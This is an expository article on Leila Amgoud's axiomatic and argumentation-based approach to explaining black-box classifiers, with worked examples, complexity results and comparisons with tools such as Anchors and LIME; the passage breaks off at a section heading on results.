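# Leila Amgoud on properties and functions for explaining black-box classifiers

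## Amgoud's papers and what counts as an explanation when every input can be checked

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example loan applications into accepted and refused. Some classifiers, such as small decision trees, are easy to read. Others, especially deep neural networks, are black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow the computation in between. Researchers in explainable AI try to explain these outputs. One approach retraces the program's internal steps, which gives explanations that are certain but is not feasible for a large neural network. Another uses only pairs of inputs and outputs. It works for any classifier, but it leaves open what an explanation must guarantee before people should trust it.

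Leila Amgoud, a CNRS researcher at the computer-science institute IRIT in Toulouse, has tried to answer that question with definitions and proofs. Her background is in argumentation theory, the formal study of arguments and the conflicts between them. Her *Complete List of Publications* (2024) includes work on it from 1998 onwards, and a 2007 paper with Mathieu Serrurier applied arguments to classification. *Explaining black-box classification models with arguments*, presented at the 2021 ICTAI conference, introduced arguments for and against a class and used them to connect explanations of classes with explanations of single decisions. *Non-Monotonic Explanation Functions* (2021), presented at ECSQARU the same year, compared explanations based on all possible inputs with explanations based on only some of them, and traced the errors of two popular tools, Anchors and LIME, to the missing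 inputs. Amgoud combined the two lines of work in a talk on 24 November 2021, *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers* (2021). Amgoud and Ben-Naim's *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (2022) then turned a list of desirable properties into axioms for explanations of classes and proved which functions satisfy them. A journal article with the same title as the talk, *Explaining black-box classifiers* (2023), followed in the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning*.

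### Features, literals and instances

The talk starts from a finite list of features, each with its possible values. One toy classifier in the talk predicts whether a person will go hiking from four yes-or-no features: vacation, concert, meeting and exhibition. A literal is a feature paired with one of its values, so (vacation, 0) means "not on vacation". A set of literals is consistent if it never gives one feature two values. An instance is an input with one value for every feature. The feature space is the set of all possible instances, and in the hiking example it has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 members. A classifier is a function that assigns one class to each instance.

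Any consistent set of literals is contained in at least one instance, since the missing features can take any values. Most of the proofs below use this fact. It requires treating every combination of values as a reasonable case, including combinations that nobody will ever meet, as Amgoud and Ben-Naim openly acknowledge.

An explanation function returns a set of explanations, either for a class or for an instance. For example, "The model predicts hiking whenever a person is on vacation" explains a class, since it applies to every instance in which the person is on vacation, while "The model predicts no hiking for this person because of a meeting" explains a single instance. Amgoud first explains the classes thoroughly, then derives the explanations for instances from those.

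### Arguments for and against a class

An argument for a class c pairs c with a consistent set of literals H such that every instance in the feature space containing H gets class c, and no proper subset of H guarantees this. An argument against c is defined the same way, except that every instance containing H gets a class other than c.

The talk illustrates both with two binary features and three classes:

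| Instance | Its literals | Class |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | (f1,0) and (f2,0) | c1 |
| x2 | (f1,0) and (f2,1) | c2 |
| x3 | (f1,1) and (f2,0) | c3 |
| x4 | (f1,1) and (f2,1) | c3 |

The literal (f1,1) occurs in x3 and x4, which both get c3, so {(f1,1)} is an argument for c3. The larger set {(f1,1), (f2,0)} also forces c3, but it is not an argument because (f2,0) is unnecessary. No single literal forces c1, because (f1,0) also occurs in x2, which gets c2, and (f2,0) also occurs in x3, which gets c3. Only the pair {(f1,0), (f2,0)} forces c1. By the same reasoning, the only argument for c2 is {(f1,0), (f2,1)}.

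There are two arguments against c1, {(f1,1)} and {(f2,1)}, because neither literal occurs in any instance of c1. The arguments against c2 are {(f1,1)} and {(f2,0)}, and the only argument against c3 is {(f1,0)}.

Amgoud's duality theorem makes one of these lists redundant. The arguments for a class are exactly the smallest consistent sets that clash with every argument against it, where two sets clash if together they give some feature two values. For c1, a set that clashes with {(f1,1)} must contain (f1,0), because 0 is the only other value f1 can take. For the same reason, a set that clashes with {(f2,1)} must contain (f2,0). The smallest set that clashes with both is {(f1,0), (f2,0)}, the same argument for c1 that the table search found, but derived without the table.

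The reverse also holds. One disagreement is enough to clash with {(f1,0), (f2,0)}, so the smallest sets that clash with it are {(f1,1)} and {(f2,1)}, which are the two arguments against c1. If features had more than two values, a given literal would clash with several others, and each could lead to a separate argument.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose H clashes with every argument against c, but some instance containing H gets another class. The whole instance is then a set of literals that rules out c, so some smallest part of it is an argument against c. This part cannot clash with H, because both belong to the same instance, and that contradicts the assumption. So H forces c. Conversely, suppose H forces c but does not clash with some argument against c. Then one instance could contain both sets, and it would have to get class c and not get it, which is impossible. *On Computing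 Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) describes a related result for explanations of single instances, a minimal hitting-set duality between "why" and "why not" explanations. Each explanation of one kind is a smallest set that shares an element with every explanation of the other kind.

When there are only two classes, an argument for one is an argument against the other. If the classifier never assigns a class c, there are no arguments for c, and the only argument against it is the empty set.

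### Explaining a single instance

An abductive explanation of an instance x is any argument for x's class whose literals all belong to x. In the four-row example, x1 has the explanation {(f1,0), (f2,0)}, x2 has {(f1,0), (f2,1)}, and x3 and x4 share {(f1,1)}. Other researchers call an abductive explanation a prime implicant or a minimal sufficient subset.

Abductive explanations explain why x got its class, and counterfactuals explain why it did not get another. Amgoud builds counterfactuals from the arguments against a class. Removing the literals that x already has from an argument against its class leaves a change that would move x out of that class. For x4, which gets c3, the only argument against c3 is {(f1,0)}. Since x4 does not have that literal, the counterfactual is also {(f1,0)}. Setting f1 to 0 turns x4 into x2, which gets c2.

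The talk states a theorem that these counterfactuals are exactly the smallest sets of changes that alter the class, but the version on the slide is not quite right. For example, a bank might accept employed applicants with savings and unemployed applicants with a guarantor, and refuse everyone else. There are then three arguments against refusal: {employed, savings}, {unemployed, guarantor} and {savings, guarantor}. The last is correct because anyone with both savings and a guarantor gets the loan, employed or not. If a refused applicant has no job, savings or guarantor, deleting what is already true of the applicant (unemployed) leaves {employed, savings}, {guarantor} and {savings, guarantor}. The last set includes an unnecessary change, since a guarantor alone would be enough. A simple repair, discarding any remaining set that contains another, makes the theorem true.

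A user may also want to know why x4 did not get c1 in particular. Changing f1 alone does not answer this, because it leads to c2. Amgoud therefore defines a specific counterfactual as a smallest set of changes that leads to the class the user asked about. To get from x4 to c1, both f1 and f2 must change to 0.

### What an explanation function should guarantee

So far these are definitions, and someone else could have chosen others. Amgoud's talk therefore lists seven properties that a reasonable explanation function should have, whatever its inner workings:

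- Non-emptiness, or existence: every instance gets at least one explanation. Later papers call this success.
- Non-triviality: the empty set is never an explanation, since it would be no use to anyone.
- Consistency: whatever explains an instance is also among the explanations of its class. (This has nothing to do with consistent sets of literals.)
- Soundness: an explanation contains only information that is relevant to the prediction.
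- Completeness: information that appears in no explanation is irrelevant to the predicted class.
- Representativity: one can recover the class of an instance from its explanations.
- Coherence: explanations that are compatible with each other concern predictions that are compatible with each other.

Coherence matters most for later work. In *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations* (2023), Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier illustrate it with a bank that says it granted one customer a loan because they were 45 or younger and refused another because they earned 50K or less. A customer aged 30 who earns 40K fits both explanations. The bank will either grant or refuse that customer's loan, so at least one of the explanations is false as a general reason.

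Abductive explanations generated from the whole feature space cannot conflict in this way. No instance can contain two of them that support different classes, because it would then have two classes. Arguments against different classes, however, can apply to the same instance without conflict. In the four-row example, {(f1,1)} is an argument against both c1 and c2, which is consistent because x3 and x4 belong to neither class.

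According to the talk, three functions have all seven properties: those that return arguments for a class, arguments against it, and abductive explanations. The slides reveal an exception. If a classifier gives every instance the same class, the only abductive explanation is the empty set, so non-triviality fails. Amgoud and Ben-Naim avoid this problem by defining classifiers to have at least two classes and to assign each class to at least one instance.

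In slides for the Toulouse AI institute ANITI, Amgoud (2022) names three uses for axioms: to show the strengths and weaknesses of existing explanation functions, to design new ones, and to build a logical theory of explanation. The paper with Ben-Naim goes furthest toward the third, because it contains characterization theorems, which identify all the functions that have a given set of properties. Accepting the properties therefore means choosing from those functions, and anyone who dislikes them all has to say which property to give up.

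Amgoud and Ben-Naim work with ten axioms for functions that explain classes, and three of the ten are enough for their main result:

- Feasibility: every reason for a class is part of at least one instance of that class.
- Representativity, in a more exact sense than the talk's: every instance of a class contains at least one of the reasons for it.
- Coherence: a reason for one class and a reason for a different class always clash.

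They prove that a function satisfies these three axioms if and only if it returns sufficient reasons, meaning consistent sets of literals that force the class throughout the feature space, and returns enough of them to cover every instance. This is striking because none of the three axioms explicitly requires reasons to force the class. To see why they must, let L be a reason for class c, and suppose an instance containing L gets another class d. By representativity, the instance also contains a reason for d. The two reasons are consistent with each other because the same instance contains both, but coherence requires reasons for different classes to be inconsistent. Hence every instance that contains L gets class c.

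Their running example, borrowed from Darwiche and Hirth, is a college that admits applicants who pass the entrance exam and meet at least one of three other conditions: having applied before, having work experience or having a good grade average. Passing the exam as a repeat applicant is a sufficient reason for admission. Passing it as a repeat applicant with a good average is also sufficient, but the average is unnecessary. They exclude such redundancy with a fourth axiom, minimality (which they call irreducibility), which requires that a reason no longer guarantee the class if any literal is removed. This leaves three reasons for admission, each combining the exam with one of the other conditions.

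They claim that the four axioms together single out the function that returns all the minimal sufficient reasons. But the axioms guarantee only that a function returns no other reasons and that the ones it returns cover every instance, so it can still omit some. In the example of the bank that accepts employed applicants with savings and unemployed applicants with a guarantor, a function could leave out {savings, guarantor} and still satisfy all four axioms, because every accepted applicant already fits one of the other two reasons. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, are more careful. They require minimality and completeness by separate axioms, and their result about minimality is only that a function's explanations lie among the minimal ones.

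The 2022 paper compares sufficient reasons with necessary reasons. A necessary reason for a class is a set of literals that every instance of the class contains. For example, passing the exam is necessary for admission to the college. Only the empty set is necessary for denial, because applicants can fail in unrelated ways. Since the empty set is compatible with any reason for admission, necessary reasons violate coherence. The axioms thus explain where the two kinds of reason differ, which a comparison of examples would not.

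Amgoud and Ben-Naim left "why not" explanations aside because, they argued, duality makes them the same concept as minimal sufficient reasons. Amgoud and Cooper returned to them in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (February 2026), using nine axioms. They found five types of counterfactual, two about literals whose absence changes the class and three about literals whose presence does. By their analysis, nearly all existing counterfactual methods produce only one of the five, a change that alters the class of the given instance with no guarantee that the same values would rule out the original class for other instances.

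### The cost of checking every input

All these guarantees depend on checking every instance in the feature space, which is easy for the four-row table but usually hard for a real classifier.

In 2023 Amgoud and colleagues wrote, citing Cooper and Marques-Silva (2021), that finding one abductive explanation for a black-box classifier is co-NP-complete. Strictly, that term applies only to yes-or-no questions, and the 2024 paper with Cooper and Debbaoui separates the tasks. Testing whether a set of literals forces a class is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, but unless P equals NP, no algorithm can settle all such claims in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Testing whether the set is also minimal is NP-hard.

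Finding an explanation is in the complexity class FP^NP, the tasks that a program could finish in polynomial time if it had a perfect solver for NP problems. The obvious procedure shows why. It starts with the whole instance, which guarantees its own class, and removes one literal at a time. After each removal, it uses the solver to check whether the remaining literals still guarantee that class, and puts the literal back if they don't. This takes only one check per feature, though each check is hard, and the literals left at the end form an abductive explanation.

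Even this is optimistic for a black box, because a solver needs a description of the classifier, such as a logical formula. Someone who can only submit inputs and see their classes has to try every instance that contains the candidate set, since any instance left out might get a different class. With 30 binary features and a candidate set of five literals, that means 2^25 instances, about 34 million. With 60 features it means 2^55, and testing that one candidate at a million queries a second would take more than 1,100 years. In their 2024 paper, Amgoud and colleagues conclude that finding explanations valid over the whole feature space takes exponential time when the classifier is a black box.

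The exceptions are mostly classifiers whose structure is open to inspection. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* lists decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotonic classifiers among the families for which one explanation is easy to compute, and notes that some harder families are still manageable in practice. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui say that the exact methods have so far succeeded only on relatively small neural networks.

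For most black boxes, explanations have to be based on a sample instead of the whole feature space. The sample is a limited set of instances with the classes the classifier gave them. Amgoud keeps the definition of an abductive explanation but checks it only against the sample, so she calls the result merely plausible.

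## Keeping every short explanation found in a sample

A plausible explanation of an instance x is a minimal set of x's literals that guarantees x's class in the sample. Amgoud's plausible explanation function returns all such sets, even those that conflict with the explanations of other instances.

This function has two strengths. First, it gives every sampled instance an explanation. No other instance contains all of x's literals, so the full set guarantees x's class in the sample, and deleting unnecessary literals from it leaves a minimal set. Second, for every true abductive explanation, either the whole set of literals or some part of it is a plausible explanation, because a set that guarantees a class throughout the feature space also guarantees it in the sample.

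*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2023) shows that finding an explanation from a sample also takes little computation. For m instances and n features, testing whether a set of literals guarantees a class in the sample takes O(mn) steps, one pass through the table. Finding a plausible explanation takes O(mn²), because deleting unnecessary literals one at a time means repeating the test for each feature. With 60 features and 10,000 sampled instances, that is at most 36 million comparisons, which take seconds on a laptop. Testing one candidate on the whole feature space could take centuries.

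Cooper and Amgoud add that explanations from a sample may be shorter and so easier to read, but their own example suggests that they can also be false. In it, a classifier assigns class 1 when f1 and f2 are both 1, or when f3 and f4 are both 1. The instance (1,1,1,1) therefore has two abductive explanations, {(f1,1), (f2,1)} and {(f3,1), (f4,1)}. In their sample of six instances, the first shrinks to {(f1,1)}, because no sampled instance has f1 at 1 and f2 at 0. This shorter explanation is false, since (1,0,0,0) gets class 0.

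### Conflicts in the hiking sample

The sample in Amgoud's hiking example contains seven of the 16 possible instances (in the table, "yes" stands for the value 1 and "no" for 0):

| Instance | Vacation | Concert | Meeting | Exhibition | Hiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | no | no | yes | no | no |
| x2 | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| x3 | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| x4 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
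| x5 | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| x6 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| x7 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

There are two plausible explanations for hiking, {(vacation,1)} and {(meeting,0)}. For not hiking there are {(vacation,0)}, {(meeting,1)} and, for x5 only, {(concert,1), (exhibition,0)}.

The function is incoherent because its explanations for different classes can apply to the same person. Someone with neither a vacation nor a meeting fits both "no vacation", which explains not hiking, and "no meeting", which explains hiking. The classifier assigns this person only one class, so at least one of the explanations is false. The other two one-literal explanations conflict in the same way for someone with both a vacation and a meeting.

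This happens because vacation and meeting have opposite values in all seven rows, so we can't tell from the sample which of them matters. The classifier might predict hiking for everyone on vacation, for everyone without a meeting, only for people who meet both conditions, or for people who meet either. All four fit the table. If vacation alone decides, both explanations that mention meetings are false. If hiking requires both conditions, the one-literal explanations for not hiking are true and those for hiking are false. In each of the four cases, some of the one-literal explanations are false.

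Whether this is a defect depends on why the values are opposite. If people on vacation never have meetings and everyone else always does, nobody can fit both explanations, and all four are correct for every possible person. Cooper and Amgoud therefore count a conflict as incoherence only if some possible instance fits both explanations. In their example, a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. A platypus fits both explanations because it feeds its young milk and lays eggs.

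Amgoud and colleagues are stricter in their 2024 paper, which allows every combination of values. In a dataset of 101 zoo animals, they explain that an antelope is a mammal because it gives milk and a crow is a bird because it has feathers. No animal in the dataset both gives milk and has feathers, but they still count the two explanations as incoherent. They suggest that constraints on the inputs might resolve such conflicts. These would have to come from outside the sample, because a missing combination may be impossible or may just not have been drawn. Cooper and Amgoud describe a plausible explanation as an abductive explanation under the artificial assumption that only the sampled instances are possible.

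### Explanations that change as the sample grows

Amgoud adds an eighth person, x8, who has a vacation and a concert, has no meeting or exhibition, and goes hiking. Since x8 contains (concert,1) and (exhibition,0), these literals can no longer explain why x5 does not go hiking. Enlarging the sample has removed an explanation, so the function is non-monotonic. The conflict between vacation and meeting remains, because x8 also has opposite values for them. The sample now contains all eight instances in which the two features differ and none of the eight in which they agree.

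A larger sample can also add explanations. Suppose a sample has two instances, (0,0) in class 0 and (0,1) in class 1. The only plausible explanation of (0,0) is {(f2,0)}. If (1,0) in class 1 is added, (f2,0) is no longer sufficient, because the new instance contains it too, and the only plausible explanation of (0,0) becomes {(f1,0), (f2,0)}. This pair was already sufficient for class 0 in the smaller sample, but it was not minimal because (f2,0) was sufficient alone. x5 gained no explanation this way, because adding either of its other literals to {(concert,1), (exhibition,0)} gives a set that contains {(vacation,0)} or {(meeting,1)}, each of which is still sufficient alone.

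Amgoud and colleagues used this two-feature example to prove something about a much wider range of functions. They consider any function that guarantees existence and minimality, with minimality judged by the sample, and has two further properties:

- Feasibility: an explanation contains only literals of the instance it explains.
- Validity: no sampled instance fits the explanation but has a different class.

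A function that satisfies feasibility, validity, minimality and existence cannot be monotonic, nor can it satisfy the converse, that a larger sample only removes explanations. In the two-instance sample, feasibility leaves four candidates for (0,0): the empty set, each literal alone, and the pair. Validity rules out the empty set and {(f1,0)}, and minimality rules out the pair, so existence requires the function to return {(f2,0)}. When (1,0) is added to the sample, the same reasoning requires the function to return the pair instead, so it loses one explanation and gains another.

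Losing explanations is a weak objection in itself, because keeping {(concert,1), (exhibition,0)} after x8 would mean giving an explanation known to be false. At the end of the talk, Amgoud asks for better non-monotonic functions. The practical drawback, though, is that a bank could give a customer one reason in March and another in June without having changed its classifier.

Cooper and Amgoud filter out some of the weaker explanations in advance by comparing their coverage, which is the set of sampled instances that contain the explanation. They discard an explanation if another one for the same instance covers everything it covers and more. For x5, {(vacation,0)} covers x1, x3, x5 and x6, while {(concert,1), (exhibition,0)} covers only x5, so this test would have removed the second before x8 refuted it. Finding an explanation that passes the test takes O(m²n²) steps. The test doesn't help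 with the main conflict, however, because {(vacation,0)} and {(meeting,1)} cover the same four instances.

### Do these results explain the errors of Anchors and LIME?

Anchors and LIME explain a black box by querying it on instances similar to the one being explained. Nina Narodytska and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that such tools could give incorrect explanations. Amgoud traced the errors to incoherence. The tools use only part of the feature space, so their explanations can conflict, and when they do, some must be false.

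However, the plausible explanation function is a simplified model of these tools. LIME fits a linear model around the instance and returns a weight for each feature. These weights do not establish that any set of literals forces the class, so they are not plausible explanations. One would have to turn them into rules before applying Amgoud's definition of coherence.

Anchors is closer, because it returns an if-then rule. It starts from an empty rule and adds literals, using fresh samples to estimate the rule's precision (how often it is right), and accepts a rule when that estimate is high enough. It can therefore return a rule even after sampling exceptions to it, which validity forbids. Even if it could sample the whole feature space, two of its rules might conflict. Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, report another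 kind of error, where the class in the rule was sometimes not the one the classifier had given the instance.

Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*, checked Anchors' rules against samples of up to 10,000 training instances. In 256 of 322 cases, the rule also fitted at least one instance of another class. Anchors may have tolerated these exceptions, or the samples it generates may not have included them, and the count does not show which. Amgoud identified a problem that Anchors would have even if it tolerated no exceptions, but the real tools also have other problems.

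### Faster searches for short explanations

Amgoud proved that no function can guarantee existence, coherence and minimality from a sample, so providing a minimal explanation for every instance means accepting that some explanations may conflict. Cooper and Amgoud accepted this in 2023 as a trade-off between computational complexity and coherence. Other researchers have since made the search faster.

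Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martínez (2025), in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, reduced the time for finding one plausible explanation from O(mn²) to O(mn). Their method lists, for each sampled instance of another class, the features on which it differs from the instance to be explained. For x5 in the original hiking sample, the lists are:

- x2: vacation, concert, meeting
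- x4: vacation, concert, meeting, exhibition
- x7: vacation, meeting, exhibition

An explanation must use at least one feature from every list. Otherwise, the instance that produced the missed list would fit the explanation despite having a different class. The minimal choices are vacation alone, meeting alone, and concert with exhibition, the same three explanations as before. Adding x8 creates a fourth list, vacation and meeting. Concert with exhibition uses neither feature, so it is no longer an explanation.

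The algorithm starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. It counts the features remaining in each list and keeps a feature if dropping it would bring any count to zero. The explanation it finds can depend on the order in which it tries the features. Trying vacation, concert, meeting and exhibition in that order leaves meeting as the explanation of x5. Trying vacation and meeting first leaves concert and exhibition, the explanation that x8 refutes.

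Returning every plausible explanation is much harder than finding one, because there may be too many to list. If the lists are {f1, f2}, {f3, f4} and so on, an explanation must include one feature from each pair, so 60 features give 2^30 explanations, more than a billion. Marques-Silva and colleagues also prove that deciding whether an explanation with at most k literals exists is NP-complete.

Their programs still handled 30 real datasets well, with 10 to 250 features and from 1,000 to over a million rows. Finding one explanation took at most 71 seconds, finding a smallest one 67 seconds, and listing up to 10,000 of them 139 seconds. These times exclude reducing the lists to the minimal explanations, which took more than 250 seconds on only seven datasets but over eight and a half hours on the slowest. The experiments explained the classes recorded in the datasets instead of querying a black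 box, so they tested the programs' speed but not whether the explanations are true of a classifier.

Marques-Silva and colleagues call plausible explanations "optimistic" because a larger sample may show that the explanations need more features. But they also give an example that favors keeping several explanations. A decision tree learned from a small sample tests only f1, so its only explanation for the instance (1,1,1,1) is {(f1,1)}. The sample supports both {(f1,1)} and {(f2,1), (f4,1)}. When they fill in the rest of the table, only the second turns out to be correct, so a user who saw only the tree's explanation would have missed it.

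Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues wanted shorter explanations without having to solve the NP-hard problem exactly. Their algorithm, CovAXp, builds an explanation up from nothing. It prefers features that occur in many of the lists not yet covered, and rejects a feature that would make an earlier choice redundant. They tested it on 35 datasets, explaining ten decisions of a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) for each. The averages are over the 322 decisions for which every method finished:

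| Method | Literals per explanation | Seconds | Share of same-class instances covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search for a smallest explanation | 2.36 | 1.36 | 10% |
| CovAXp | 2.48 | 0.11 | 13% |
| The 2025 algorithm | 3.44 | 0.15 | 5% |
| Anchors | 4.16 | 62.0 | 26% |

CovAXp's explanations were close to the shortest possible length, and it never took much more than a second. Unlike Anchors, the first three methods never returned an explanation that fitted a sampled instance of another class, but this was guaranteed because the test used the same sample that produced the explanations.

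The last column shows that an explanation from the 2025 algorithm fitted, on average, only 5% of the sampled instances with the right class. An explanation that fits few instances has had few chances to fail. For example, {(concert,1), (exhibition,0)} remained an explanation in the hiking sample because it fitted only x5. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 paper measured how often explanations conflict or how often they hold outside the sample.

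### Estimating the error on unseen instances

Koriche and colleagues do try to measure the error outside the sample. They allow an explanation to have exceptions, and define its precision error as the probability that a random instance fitting the explanation has a different class from the instance explained. Their method draws random instances, records the classifier's answers, and uses a constraint solver to look for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes, using at most k literals from the instance explained. The rule predicts that instance's class when all the rule's literals are present and the other class otherwise.

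Learning theory shows that, for d binary features, (2/ε²)(k ln d + ln(2/δ)) samples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the rule's overall error rate is within ε of the lowest possible for rules with k literals. For five literals, 60 features, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about 4,800 samples. Doubling the number of features adds only about 700.

Koriche and colleagues then argue that the precision error, averaged over instances, is no higher than the rule's overall error rate. This step is not correct as stated, because the proof treats the rule as fixed, although the solver chooses a new one for each instance. Suppose there are two binary features, all four instances are equally likely, only (1,1) gets class 1, and explanations can use at most one literal. For (1,1), the rule "class 1 if f1 is 1, otherwise class 0" is wrong on one of the four instances, but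 that is one of only two where f1 is 1, so its precision error is 1/2. For each of the other three instances, no permitted rule makes fewer mistakes than "always class 0", which is also wrong on one instance in four and has a precision error of 1/4. The average precision error is therefore 5/16, while the overall error rate is 1/4 for every rule chosen.

Even without this gap, the result would not guarantee that every individual explanation is reliable. Koriche and colleagues warn that their bound holds only on average, because a rule's errors can be concentrated in the cases where it applies. A rule for a rare class can have a low overall error rate because it rarely applies, and still be wrong most of the time when it does.

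Their experiments are more direct evidence. They explained the decisions of neural networks on 25 datasets, with at most five literals per explanation, and estimated the precision error from 1,000 random instances. Their method had a lower average error than Anchors on every dataset. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Anchors, because it samples inputs resembling its training data, while the test drew uniformly from all combinations of values, including some that may never occur in practice. The solver's own explanations had an average error below 20% on 20 of the datasets, but the averages ranged from 2% on a dataset of iris flowers to 66% on one of primary tumors.

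## Withholding explanations that conflict

No function can guarantee existence, coherence and minimality for every sample. In their 2024 paper, Amgoud and colleagues prove this with three rows:

| Instance | f1 | f2 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

x1 and x3 differ only in f2, so an explanation of x1 must include (f2,1), or it would fit x3 as well. That literal is enough to guarantee class 0 in the sample, so the only minimal explanation of x1 is {(f2,1)}. Likewise, x2 and x3 differ only in f1, and the only minimal explanation of x2 is {(f1,1)}. Existence requires the function to return both explanations. But they support different classes, and the unseen instance (1,1) fits both, so coherence forbids returning them together.

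The proof relies on validity, the rule that an explanation never fits a sampled instance of another class. Validity follows from existence and coherence. Existence guarantees that x3 has an explanation of its own. If an explanation of x1, which belongs to a different class, also fitted x3, then x3 would contain both explanations. The two would be compatible despite supporting different classes, so the function would be incoherent.

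According to the 2024 paper's related-work section, Amgoud first proved the theorem in her single-author 2023 journal article. Amgoud and colleagues also present it as new in their conference paper of the same year.

The conflict described by the theorem arises only in some samples. Without x3, a function could explain x1 by {(f1,0)} and x2 by {(f1,1)}, which are minimal and coherent. The conflict can also arise with only two classes. Suppose (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) are in class 0, while (1,0,1) and (0,0,0) are in class 1. Then (0,1,0) differs from (0,0,0) only in f2, and (1,0,1) differs from (0,0,1) only in f1. The only minimal explanations of (0,1,0) and (1,0,1) are again {(f2,1)} and {(f1,1)}, which conflict.

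The plausible explanation function does not satisfy coherence, and some later functions do not satisfy minimality. In *Non-Monotonic Explanation Functions*, Amgoud had already proposed a function that does not satisfy existence. When two explanations conflict, it withholds both.

### Turning explanations into arguments

Amgoud's talk describes the function in four steps:

1. Build the arguments. An argument pairs a class with a minimal set of literals that guarantees the class in the sample. At least one sampled instance must contain the set, a condition that is missing from the slides but that Amgoud and colleagues state in 2023.
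2. Find the attacks. Two arguments attack each other if they support different classes and some instance in the feature space could fit both.
3. Form every maximal conflict-free set, meaning a set of arguments that do not attack each other and to which no other argument can be added without creating an attack.
4. Accept only the arguments that belong to all of these sets. The explanations of an instance are the accepted arguments for its class whose literals it contains.

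Every attack concerns instances outside the sample. If a sampled instance fitted both arguments, its class would already have refuted one of them.

The hiking sample gives five arguments:

| Argument | Class it supports | Arguments that attack it |
|---|---|---|
| No vacation | Not hiking | No meeting |
| Meeting | Not hiking | Vacation |
| Concert but no exhibition | Not hiking | Vacation; no meeting |
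| Vacation | Hiking | Meeting; concert but no exhibition |
| No meeting | Hiking | No vacation; concert but no exhibition |

There are four maximal conflict-free sets. One contains the three arguments for not hiking, and another contains the two arguments for hiking. The third contains "vacation" and "no vacation", and the fourth contains "meeting" and "no meeting". No argument belongs to all four, so the function provides no explanation for anyone's result.

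The third and fourth sets would each explain the predictions for all seven people, one by vacations and the other by meetings. The talk ends by considering what would follow from selecting either set, but the data give no reason to prefer one, because vacation and meeting have opposite values in every row. Adding an eighth person, x8, refutes "concert but no exhibition" but doesn't help, because each of the other four arguments still has an attacker.

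Amgoud and colleagues prove that this function accepts exactly the arguments with no attackers, so the sets are unnecessary. An argument without attackers can join any conflict-free set, so it belongs to all the maximal ones. If an argument has an attacker, some maximal set contains the attacker and therefore excludes the argument. The amount of evidence on each side therefore doesn't affect the result. "Concert but no exhibition" fits only one person in the hiking sample, but it would eliminate both reasons for hiking even if nothing else attacked them.

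### Gaining and losing explanations

This function is also non-monotonic, and a larger sample can add explanations as well as remove them. Suppose (0,0) is in class 0 and (1,1) is in class 1. Each of the four literals is an argument by itself and has an attacker, so the function returns nothing. Adding (0,1) in class 0 refutes {(f2,1)} as a reason for class 1. That argument was the only attacker of {(f1,0)}, so the function now returns {(f1,0)} for both instances in class 0. It still returns nothing for (1,1), because {(f1,1)} and {(f2,0)} still attack each other.

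Adding an instance can also remove an explanation. If the sample contains (0,0) in class 0 and (1,0) in class 1, the function explains them by {(f1,0)} and {(f1,1)}. Adding (1,1) in class 1 creates a new argument for class 1, {(f2,1)}, which is compatible with {(f1,0)}. The function therefore no longer returns {(f1,0)}, although it is still consistent with every sampled instance. Amgoud and colleagues used the same three instances in 2024 to show that a related function is non-monotonic.

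The plausible explanation function drops an explanation only when a new instance refutes it, but Amgoud's function can also drop one because a new instance produces a conflicting explanation. A bank using Amgoud's function could stop giving a customer a true explanation after adding another customer's data, even if those data are consistent with that explanation.

### Selecting some of the sets

Amgoud and colleagues looked for less cautious functions in 2023. They kept the same arguments and attacks but used stable extensions, which are conflict-free sets that attack every argument outside them. Because all attacks here are mutual and no argument attacks itself, the stable extensions are the maximal conflict-free sets.

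A selection function first decides which sets to consider:

- Max keeps all of them.
- Card keeps the sets with the most arguments.
- Card-i keeps the sets that explain the most instances.
- Card-c keeps the sets that explain the most classes.
- Mix applies Card-i and then applies Card-c to the sets that remain.

Two further options, Incl-i and Incl-c, are looser versions of Card-i and Card-c. They keep a set unless another set explains everything it explains and more.

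An inference rule then determines which arguments to accept. The universal rule accepts those that appear in every selected set, and the existential rule accepts those that appear in at least one. Combining Max with the universal rule gives the 2021 function, while combining it with the existential rule accepts every argument and so gives the plausible explanation function.

They prove that the universal rule always gives coherence, since arguments that share a conflict-free set cannot attack each other. The existential rule does not, because it can take conflicting arguments from different sets. Only Max with the existential rule guarantees existence. They therefore reject combining the existential rule with any narrower selection, since this guarantees neither property.

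The running example has seven instances, three classes, eight arguments and nine stable extensions. With the universal rule, Max explains no instances, while Card and Mix explain five. Card-i is meant to explain as many instances as possible, but it explains only two. This is because the three sets it selects have only one argument in common, even though each set explains six of the seven instances.

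On the hiking sample, Card-i, Card-c and Mix all select the vacation set and the meeting set, which share no arguments, so nobody gets an explanation. Card selects the three reasons for not hiking, so all four people who do not hike get an explanation and the three who do hike get none. Amgoud and colleagues warn that Card can favor one class in this way, although the set they cite as an example supports three classes.

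Choosing one of the tied sets at random would keep the explanations coherent and explain everyone in the hiking sample. But it might tell people that their vacations determined the outcome when the sample supports meetings as an explanation equally well.

### Results on five datasets

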